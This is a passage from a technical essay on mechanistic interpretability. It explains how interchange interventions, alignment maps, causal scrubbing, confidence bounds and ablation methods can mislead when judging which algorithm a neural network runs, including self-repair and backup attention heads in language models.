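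A network can also get a perfect score while using a different method from the algorithm being tested. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018, to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a site that appeared to hold the relation between the two words, again with an IIA of 1.00. But a further rotation split the site into two parts that each held the identity of one word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the site passed the test even though the network could have worked out the relation later, perhaps by looking up the pair. The same check on the equality network scored about 50%, no better than chance, so its site apparently did hold the relation.

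The search itself can create a match. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, it couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Restricting the search to rotations matters because a completely unrestricted alignment map can fit practically any algorithm.

### A site that scores 0.78

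Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, show how much an intermediate score can leave out. They trained GPT-2 small to judge a logical formula about six tokens. The correct output is (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where o₁ means "the third and fifth tokens differ", o₂ means "the first and sixth differ" and o₃ means "the second and fourth are the same". The network was right 99.7% of the time, and they kept only the inputs it got right so that ordinary mistakes wouldn't count against the algorithm.

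We can't tell from the outputs how the network does this, because (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃) always has the same truth value as (o₁ and o₂) or o₃. Li and colleagues first tested the least specific hypothesis, that some site holds the output. As expected, DAS found an almost perfect site at the end of the text. It also found one at position 77 in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

One might conclude that the earlier site holds a noisy copy of the output. But suppose it holds only o₃, without any noise. After a swap, the network combines o₃ from the source with "o₁ and o₂" from the base. The hypothesis predicts the source's output. If o₃ is true in the source, both are true and the swap passes. If o₃ is false, the swap passes only when base and source agree on "o₁ and o₂". So, if o₃ is independent of the rest,

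IIA = 1 − P(o₃ false in the source) × P(base and source differ on "o₁ and o₂")

With o₁, o₂ and o₃ each true half of the time, "o₁ and o₂" is true a quarter of the time, and two random inputs differ on it with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾, or ⅜. The expected IIA is 1 − ½ × ⅜, or 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. Other choices of pairs give very different scores for the same site and the same false hypothesis:

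| Test pairs | Expected IIA for "this site holds the output" |
|---|---|
| Random, with o₁, o₂ and o₃ each true half of the time | 0.81 |
| Random, but with o₃ true 90% of the time | 0.96 |
| "o₁ and o₂" false in every input | 1.00 |
| Base and source always differ on "o₁ and o₂" | 0.50 |

An investigator could thus report anything from chance to a perfect match for the same network, site and algorithm by choosing different pairs. An IIA has little meaning unless the report also describes how the investigator chose them.

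### Sorting inputs by whether their swaps succeed

Li and colleagues tested swaps between all pairs in a sample of inputs, without needing to guess what the site held. They drew the results as an *interchangeability graph*, in which each input is a point and a line joins two inputs if the swap succeeds in both directions. The hypothesis works perfectly within a clique, which is a group in which every input is joined to every other.

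Finding the largest clique is computationally hard, and one failed swap can break up an otherwise good group. The researchers therefore look for near-cliques, in which at least 98% of the possible lines are present. Their program starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely connected, and stops when the density would fall below 98%. It takes the largest group it finds and can then repeat the search on the remaining inputs. To check that the groups aren't an accident of the sample, the researchers train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

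In the main group, "o₁ and o₂" was always false, and in the remainder it was always true. When "o₁ and o₂" is false, the output equals o₃, so a site that holds only o₃ looks as if it holds the output. The researchers inferred that the algorithm was missing the variable "o₁ and o₂". When they added it, DAS found a nearly perfect site for it at position 81 in layer 7. An earlier site, at position 78 in layer 5, matched the variable only partly, and sorting the inputs again suggested that it held o₁ alone.

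The site for "o₁ and o₂" is good evidence that the network uses the first formula, since the second never computes that term. The researchers say the process recovers the algorithm from scratch, but this overstates it a little, because they already knew the formula and one of their two classifiers used the true values of o₁, o₂ and o₃ to describe the groups. The groups could be much harder to interpret in a task whose intermediate variables are unknown.

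High scores within a group also need checking. When "o₁ and o₂" is true, the output is always true, so the hypothesis predicts that swaps within that group never change the output, and a site with no function would score high too. The main group is more informative because its outputs can be true or false, and the hypothesis predicts that some swaps will change them.

The same problem affects one of Li and colleagues' experiments on larger models. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for a site that holds the language spoken in a city. The best site had an IIA of 14.3% on new pairs, but sorting the inputs produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. Within each group, swapping one city's language for another's shouldn't change the answer, so we would expect these scores even if the swap did nothing.

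Their experiment with Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, is more convincing. The model read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to say who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The successful group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, so swaps within it had to change the answer from one name to another. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 90% on inputs selected by a classifier that used only the statement's position, and 98% on inputs selected by one that used the model's internal features. The model seems to rely on position near the ends of the list and on something else in the middle, which would make position only a heuristic for this task.

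### Combining several partial algorithms

If a network uses different procedures on different inputs, no single algorithm will match it well. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) therefore assign each input to one of several algorithms. They assign inputs that fit none of these to a trivial algorithm, which specifies no intermediate steps and so can't be wrong about them.

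They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One candidate algorithm adds the first two numbers and then the third, and others start with a different pair. In the first four layers, DAS could find each of the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 only the total remained. In the layers between, every non-trivial candidate matched the network only partly. The one that starts with the first two numbers matched better than those that start with another pair, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can add those two before it reaches the third.

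To combine candidates, the researchers set a minimum IIA and look for the largest group of inputs on which a single candidate reaches it. They assign that group to the candidate and repeat the search on the remaining inputs. They score the result by its IIA and by the share of inputs that received a non-trivial algorithm. With a low minimum IIA, a poor explanation can cover every input, but raising the minimum leaves more inputs unexplained.

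The trade-off was clear in a second task, in which the network evaluated logical expressions such as "not (*X* and not *Y*)". When the required IIA was 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half of the 64 possible inputs, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the requirement was 80%, every candidate, single or combined, covered all the inputs, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

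Combining algorithms makes it easier to get a good match, and the two scores don't account for this. The researchers choose the groups after seeing which swaps succeed, and each group's score uses only swaps between its own members. With enough candidates and small enough groups, the combination would approach a lookup table. A classifier like the one Li and colleagues use provides some protection against this, because it has to sort inputs that weren't used to form the groups. A simple rule for choosing between the algorithms, such as "use this one when *X* is above 6", would also be more credible than a list of inputs.

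### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary interchange intervention leaves everything outside the swapped site as it was on the base input, so it doesn't test whether the written algorithm is missing something. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a related method that does test this. The investigator makes every replacement that should leave the network's performance unchanged if the hypothesis is right, rather than predicting how a swap will change the output.

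Suppose the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number in the input is above 3, B checks the second number in the same way, D combines the results with "or", and C doesn't matter. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. C's activation can come from any input. The method makes as many such replacements as possible at once, working back from the output. A replacement activation may also be computed with other activations replaced, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls a recursive interchange intervention. If performance drops, the hypothesis is missing something.

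For the site that holds only o₃, causal scrubbing gives the same result as IIA. To test whether the site holds the output, the investigator replaces its activation with one from another input with the same output, and draws everything else from a random input. The network would again be right 81% of the time, because both tests combine o₃ from one input with o₁ and o₂ from another. This score also depends on the choice of inputs. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't rule out every wrong hypothesis. It tests only whether a component and its supposed variable divide the inputs into the same groups.

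### Confidence guarantees for a score

IIA is an average over a sample of swaps, so it has a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to calculate one that doesn't depend on assumptions about the network. To estimate an IIA to within ±ε with confidence 1 − δ, it's enough to test

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random pairs. For ±0.05 at 95% confidence, that is 738 pairs. The formula applies to one site, chosen in advance. If the investigator searches 1,000 combinations of layer and position and reports the best, dividing δ by 1,000 raises the requirement to about 2,100 pairs for each. The test pairs must also be new, not the ones used to fit a rotation.

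The formula also assumes that the investigator fixes *n* beforehand. Someone who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good will overstate it. Asiaee offers *confidence sequences*, margins that remain valid however often one checks. The simple version needs many swaps, but another adapts to how much the results vary. In one case, the adaptive version needed 64 swaps to confirm an IIA of at least 0.90, while the simple version needed 1,141. The investigator can also test more of the swaps that seem likely to fail, as long as the calculation gives them correspondingly less weight.

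These guarantees apply only to the stated distribution of inputs and swaps. Asiaee trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and tested a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The simplified version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Each estimate is valid for its own swap rate. Asiaee notes that the method certifies the estimate but can't establish that the simplified version captures the network's real causal structure.

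Testing more random pairs is also an inefficient way to choose between two specific hypotheses. "This site holds the output" and "this site holds o₃" predict different results only when o₃ is false in the source and the two inputs differ in the value of (o₁ AND o₂), which happens in 3 of 16 random pairs. If the network has no noise, one swap with such a pair can decide between them.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this idea into a procedure that repeatedly picks an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree and discards those that predicted its result wrongly. It stops when no permitted intervention can distinguish the candidates that are left. They tested it on networks that read coloured three-digit numbers. Each digit's ink colour tracked its size, so ordinary images couldn't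 show whether a network was using shape or colour. The procedure determined which one it was using with an average of 13.6 edits per image.

The procedure's guarantee holds only if the initial candidates include the correct description. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could certify a wrong description without warning. Khanzadeh and colleagues found that 20 additional random interventions exposed 69% of these invalid certificates.

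## When a perfect match to an algorithm means nothing

Testing more swaps makes an IIA more precise, but the score also depends on the alignment map, which the investigator chooses. DAS allows only rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, if a network solves a task, every algorithm for that task has an alignment map that matches it perfectly to the network. A perfect score would then provide no information about which algorithm the network runs.

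### How the map can supply the answers

An unrestricted map can compute an algorithm's variable itself, so the variable doesn't have to be present in the network. In the earlier swap between 341 + 285 = 626 and 148 + 236 = 384, only the second sum has a units carry. Suppose each sum produces a distinct state in some layer. The map can assign any coordinates to these states, such as (1, 1) for 341 + 285 and (2, 2) for 148 + 236. The first coordinate can then represent the carry, with 1 meaning "no carry" and 2 meaning "carry".

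To give 341 + 285 the carry from the other sum, the investigator replaces its first coordinate, which produces (2, 1). No input has these coordinates, so the map can translate them back into any unused internal state. One map can translate them into a state from which the rest of the network outputs 636, as column addition predicts. Another could use a state that leads to 624, as an algorithm that computes the last digit separately from the rest predicts. The same network would then match both algorithms.

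This works for every pair of inputs because the swapped coordinates identify both inputs. The map effectively contains a lookup table with an entry for each pair. Without a swap, the map has no effect because translating a state into coordinates and back returns the original state.

The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. This is true of texts and digital images.
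2. No two inputs produce the same internal state in any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gets every input right.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly meets the second assumption, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that in practice language models can produce nearly all of their possible outputs.

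The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of swaps, or that a map found this way would work on new inputs.

### Matching networks that can't do the task

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network, which can bend the internal space as well as turn it. They used Geiger and colleagues' task, in which a network checks whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With rotations, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted much worse in the third layer than in the first two, but with the reversible network it fitted almost perfectly in all three. Even when the network being tested had random weights, the most flexible reversible network reached an IIA of over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

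But one algorithm stayed near 50% with every map. It copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in a single step. Further checks suggested that the network held the necessary information but the map wasn't flexible enough to use it. Trained maps are therefore much less powerful than the one in the proof.

The researchers also tested indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from many stages of training. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the later clause repeats the first name or the second. With a flexible map in the middle layer, untrained models of all four sizes, from 31 to 410 million weights, matched the algorithm perfectly. The 31M and 70M models still couldn't do the task after full training. The map matched them to the algorithm too, but less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues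 suspect that late training made the small models' internal states too similar for the map to separate easily.

The map itself seems to have learned the task. When the researchers fitted it to the untrained 31M model, its error stayed level for about 2,000 training steps and then fell suddenly, much as in grokking.

Using the same input as both base and source would expose the untrained models. The swap then leaves the network's state unchanged, so the network gives its usual answer, which is often wrong if the model is untrained. Investigators should therefore report the network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA. This check doesn't help with a network that can do the task, which is the case the theorem covers.

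### Choosing how flexible the map should be

Restricting the map to rotations assumes the network stores each variable along straight directions in its internal space. If it doesn't, the test can reject an algorithm the network runs. But with no restriction on the map, the test can accept any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

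How serious this is depends on how networks store variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues cite circular representations of the days of the week as evidence of non-linear storage, but a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate if the investigator swaps two dimensions together.

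The best evidence for rotations comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers already knew. Let *a*, *b* and *c* each mean that a particular pair of objects matches. The formulas "(*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*)" and "*b* and (*a* or *c*)" always have the same truth value, but they use different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to hold the variables of one formula in their second layer, then tested both formulas:

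| Formula the network learned to use | Formula tested | IIA with a rotation | IIA with a flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*) | The same | About 1.00 | About 1.00 |
| (*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*) | *b* and (*a* or *c*) | About 0.75 | Almost as high |
| *b* and (*a* or *c*) | The same | About 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *b* and (*a* or *c*) | (*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*) | About 0.65 | 1.00 |

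Rotations identified the right formula both times, and the flexible map couldn't. But the researchers had trained the network to store the variables in particular neurons, which made this an easy case for rotations. A network that isn't trained this way may store its variables less neatly.

### When a rotation misleads

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that even a rotation can find a variable the network doesn't use. In its hypothetical example, a language model correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no connection to anything later in the model. The model behaves exactly as before, yet a rotation can make gender appear to control the verb.

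Some invented numbers show how. Let *g* be the new neuron's activation, −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". Let *n* be the value that determines the verb, with "is" below 0 and "are" above it. Both subjects are singular, so suppose that *n* is −0.5 for each. Rotating the axes by 45° creates an axis that mixes *g* and *n* equally. A swap along this axis changes *n* to

*n*′ = *n*_base + ½[(*g*_source + *n*_source) − (*g*_base + *n*_base)]

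When "the man" is the base and "the woman" is the source, *n* rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model writes "are". The opposite swap lowers *n* to −1.5, and the model writes "is". Both results match the false rule that the model uses "is" for men and "are" for women.

The researchers call this a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. This example can be detected because the model writes "is" after "the woman" when nobody intervenes. A parasite feature that agreed with the model's ordinary behaviour would be harder to detect. *Parasite Features* reports parasite features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, found using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

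### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A strict limit on the map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined networks small enough for researchers to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be written as "(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)" or as "(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)", among other ways.

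The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They found an average of 536 ways to read each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. In a separate search, they tried to match the variables of two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons, without rotation. They found 159 mappings with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

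There are so many readings partly because a neuron's activations don't determine where "off" ends and "on" begins. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when only one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if the boundary is set at 0.5, and "and" if it is set at 1.5.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

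These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. They treat the same algorithm found in two places as two conflicting explanations, although a network could contain two copies. A circuit that computes XOR by itself also isn't necessarily the one the full network relies on. And XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so it provides unusually little evidence for choosing between explanations. But the perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, because no flexible map produced them.

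One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. This seems reasonable for XOR, since the two formulas agree on every input. It is less satisfactory when the explanations disagree about untested inputs, as column addition and a bag of heuristics might on longer sums.

### States that no input produces

A swap can also give the predicted answer by putting the network into a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* explains this geometrically. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it is outside the disc. Some swaps will leave the natural region unless it is a box with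 sides parallel to the axes. In experiments with three common methods, including Boundless DAS, the altered states differed measurably from natural ones.

Unusual values in an altered state are often harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, for example, an unusual value with the right sign has the same effect as a normal one. The altered state becomes a problem when it activates a part of the network that is otherwise inactive.

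In the paper's example, a network has three neurons and answers "A" if any of them is active. Natural A inputs activate one of the first two neurons, and B inputs activate none. The researchers added the average difference between the A states and the B states to each of two B states. The network answered "A" both times, as expected if it uses this difference to recognize A. But in one case, only the third neuron was active, and no natural input activates it, so that result is weak evidence of how the network normally recognizes A.

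To reduce the problem, the researchers fitted the alignment map with a penalty that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the same values for the algorithm's variables. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty made the altered states more natural without lowering the IIA. In small artificial tasks, maps fitted with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of the fitting.

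But keeping the states close to natural ones doesn't rule out the kind of map in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Such a map could send each swapped combination to a point very close to the natural state of an input that already has the predicted answer.

### What a high score supports

The most informative control is to test the map on values that were not used to fit it. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the sentences used to fit the map. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names in the test sentences, the flexible map failed on the untrained 410M model. On the trained model it still scored perfectly, and a rotation scored reasonably high. Apparently, the map for the untrained model had memorized particular names, while the map for the trained model used something that applies to names in general.

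For addition, an investigator could fit the map on some pairs of digits and test it on others. Fitting it on three-digit sums and testing it on six-digit ones would be a stronger test of whether the network runs a general algorithm. If the same site held the carry in both, the network would be less likely to be relying on a set of rules for particular short sums.

An investigator can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores nearly as high, the score provides little evidence about what the network learned. A *control task* checks for memorization by replacing the variable with an arbitrary one, such as a coin toss for each name. A map that fits the coin tosses as well as the real variable is probably memorizing. Researchers developed control tasks for probes, because a flexible enough probe can also memorize the answers it is supposed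 to read from the network.

An investigator can report the IIA for maps of several levels of flexibility. The 410M Pythia model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only as training advanced, and rotations came close only at the end, so training had evidently made the variable easier to find. Linear maps can also be restricted further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines representations using linear maps that can't lengthen any vector, so they can't turn a faint signal into a strong one. Comparing maps in this way shows readers how much the result depends on the choice of map, though it doesn't determine how simple a map has to be before its score counts as evidence.

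Suppose a rotation gives a high IIA on new values, while the untrained copy and the rival algorithms score much lower. This is good evidence that the network holds the information the variable needs, and that changing it at that site affects the output as the algorithm predicts. But it doesn't prove that the network uses the variable in normal operation, because a parasite feature could produce the same scores. One check is to remove the direction that carries the information. In the example with "the man" and "the woman", deleting the gender neuron would leave every answer unchanged, so the model can't have been using it to choose the verb.

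## Removing parts, and how self-repair and backups distort the result

Deleting the gender neuron is an ablation, and investigators also use ablation to judge whether a network runs an algorithm or a bag of heuristics. If a column adder works out every carry in one component, removing that component should cause *catastrophic degradation*, making the adder get every sum with a carry wrong. A bag of heuristics should show *graceful degradation*, with accuracy falling gradually as the investigator removes more rules.

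This reasoning can fail in both directions. An algorithm doesn't have to depend on any single part. A network that adds modulo 113 with five dials may survive the loss of one, since other networks work with three or four. Heuristics can also all depend on one shared component. How performance declines also depends on how the investigator removes the parts and what they measure.

### What to put in place of a missing part

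Later layers will read some value where the component's activation used to be, so the investigator has to choose a replacement.

| Ablation | Replacement | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | The component may never produce this value normally |
| Mean | The average activation over a chosen set of inputs | Keeps whatever those inputs have in common |
| Resample | The activation on another input, drawn at random | Inserts information about the other input |
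| Counterfactual | The activation on a matched input that lacks the relevant information | Needs a suitable match for every test input |
| Optimal | The fixed value that does the least damage | Depends on the inputs used to find it |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two kinds of damage a replacement can do deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing adds false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training.

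Consider an invented neuron with an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. Zero might seem to mean "no information", but it lies beyond the value for "false". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this with a *dose*,

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

where *v* is the replacement, *m* is the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ is the counterpart's activation minus the original one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the distinction between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its counterpart's activation. For the true statement, *m* is 3 and Δ is −2, so zero ablation is a dose of −3. The later layers receive a signal for "false" three times as strong as a real false statement would produce.

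Spoofing can account for most of the measured damage. Li and Janson tested the removal of attention heads and MLP layers from GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. None of the four replacements contains information about the current input, so the extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing.

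An investigator can find the optimal value by starting from the average and adjusting it gradually to reduce the network's errors, as *MIB* (2025) describes. The result depends on the test set. If 90% of the test statements were true, a fixed value of 4 would keep the network right on 90% of them, and the neuron would look almost unnecessary.

The choice of replacement also affects how large a circuit appears to be. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit needed more components to perform well when the rest of the network was set to zero than when it was set to its average. Repeating the experiment with a different replacement is a sensible precaution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did this by rerunning its main zero-ablation tests with averages.

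### One bag of heuristics, several curves

Suppose ten rules each add 1 to the right answer's logit, and the strongest rival answer has a logit of 6.5. Removing three rules still leaves the right answer ahead by 0.5, but removing a fourth puts the rival ahead.

| Rules removed | Lead over a rival with 6.5 logits | Probability of the right answer, if these are the only two | Accuracy if the rival always has 6.5 | Accuracy if rivals are spread evenly from 0.5 to 9.5 |
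|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 82% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62% | 100% | 70% |
| 4 | −0.5 | 38% | 0% | 60% |
| 5 | −1.5 | 18% | 0% | 50% |

Removing rules lowers the bag's logits gradually, but its accuracy either collapses at the fourth removal or declines gradually, depending on how strong the rival answers are on the test inputs. Someone who removed each rule separately and measured only accuracy against a rival with 6.5 logits would conclude that none of the ten rules matters.

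Performance can also decline smoothly when a network has a bottleneck. If an adder represents the carry as the average of ten neurons, removing each one takes away a tenth of the signal. Removing the most influential parts first also makes almost any network's decline look steeper. Plotting the right answer's lead in logits alongside accuracy at least shows whether an apparent collapse is only the point where a wrong answer's logit becomes higher than the right answer's.

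### Direct and total effect

In this example, each rule makes the same contribution whatever happens to the others, but in real networks a component's contribution often depends on other components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes two measures of a component's importance. The *direct effect* of removing a component is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original activation. The *total effect* is the change when later components can respond to the removal.

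Suppose a head adds 2 logits to the right answer, but removing it costs only 0.6. Later changes made up the other 1.4 logits, so 70% of the loss was repaired. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the formula

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect = −0.6 − (−2) = 1.4

The formula can't be used to tell where the 1.4 logits came from. A later component may have started doing the missing head's job. Or a later component may have been subtracting 1.4 logits in response to the head, and stopped once the head was gone. In that case, the head's net contribution was only 0.6 logits even before it was removed, and no component has replaced it.

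| What the later component does | Its contribution before | Its contribution after | Effect of removing only this component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over as a backup | 0 | +1.4 | None |
| Opposes the head | −1.4 | 0 | The right answer gains 1.4 |

"Self-repair" usually covers both cases. Removing the later component from an otherwise intact network can distinguish them when only one is present, though a real component may be a mixture of the two.

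### Backup heads

The first well-documented case comes from the circuit for indirect object identification, in which three heads called *name movers* copy the remaining name ("Mary") to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three from GPT-2 small, Mary's lead over John fell by only 5%, although they had expected the task to fail. Eight other heads had taken over much of the copying. In the intact network, four of these *backup name movers* already behaved much like name movers. The other four were more varied, and two of them, for instance, attended equally to both names.

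*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups compensate, using its own set of prompts. Removing the name movers reduced the lead from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The paper describes the backups as dormant, which is too strong for the group as a whole, since it was already contributing before the removal.

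Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups were caused by *dropout*, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-weight model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and removed whole attention layers by resampling. On one prompt, layer 20 contributed more when they removed layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. When they removed middle layers, changes of all kinds in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logits.

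It is still unclear why a network would have backups for damage it never suffers. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that each does it only if it still needs doing. This fits their observation that the backup name movers also move names in ordinary text. The backups start moving names on the original task, too, when given the input that the name movers normally get. However, Rushing and Nanda report that some basic types of head don't seem to have backups, so having several heads for the same job can't be a general rule.

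### Opposition that disappears

In the same model, McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely answer, but lower it less when an attention layer that favours that answer is removed. These MLPs provided more of the repair when the removed layer was deeper, and almost all of it when layer 23 of 32 was removed.

GPT-2 small has attention heads with a similar role. They lower the score of a word that earlier layers already predict if the word has appeared in the text, which is called *copy suppression*. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction, so these heads suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on indirect object identification to two such heads. Other heads had no large negative effect before the removal but began to contribute after it, so both mechanisms seem to operate in the same circuit.

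Layers often oppose each other even when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites). The reversal grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution, so removing a layer would also remove much of the correction to it. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the results on the name movers.

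Ahmad and colleagues go further, arguing that self-repair in general is a response already present in the intact network. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps from their values for the original statement to their values for its counterpart, and measured how later components responded. Of 81 components, 68 responded in a reliably linear way, and 52 of those opposed the change. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its response would stay flat and then rise.

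The straight lines also predicted the responses at intermediate steps left out of the fit. But the experiment covers only one task, with one-word answers. Ahmad and colleagues call any component that moves against the change a *counterweight*, which includes a backup whose contribution rises steadily from 0.57 to 1.68. So their result is better evidence that the response is gradual than that the components opposed the answer beforehand. Gong and colleagues' backups also responded gradually, contributing more as more of the name movers were removed.

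### Repair by rescaling

Some repair requires no response from any head or neuron. Before a transformer converts its final state into logits, it divides the state by a measure of its overall size, a step called *layer normalization*. Removing a component that agreed with the rest makes the state smaller. The network then divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more. If *S* is the divisor before the removal and *S*′ the divisor after it, Rushing and Nanda show that

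change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the removed head supplied 2 of that, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.05. The logit changes by 0.05 × 15 − 1.05 × 2 = −1.35. This drop is 0.65 smaller than the expected 2, so about a third of the head's contribution appears to have been repaired.

The rescaling also increases the rivals' logits. If the strongest rival's logit was 12, it is now 12.6, and the right answer leads by 1.05, compared with 1 without rescaling. Rescaling restored almost none of the lead. Leaving aside any fixed offsets, it also can't change which answer comes first, because it multiplies every logit by the same factor.

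Differences in method may partly explain why estimates of the effect of rescaling vary so much. Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as only a rough guide. They measured the logit of the right token alone, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect on it was largest. Ahmad and colleagues measured the gap between "true" and "false", and found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. They also swapped activations between statements, which doesn't necessarily make the final state smaller.

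Zero ablation is especially prone to rescaling. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens when the head's output was replaced by resampling, 99% when it was replaced with an average and 100% when it was set to zero. For another head in the model's last layer, setting its output to zero sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been helping.

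### How an algorithm can look like heuristics

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several models on ordinary text and found that repair was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, changes later in the model might replace a small part of its contribution on one token and more than all of it on another. The neurons involved also varied from token to token. In one example, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

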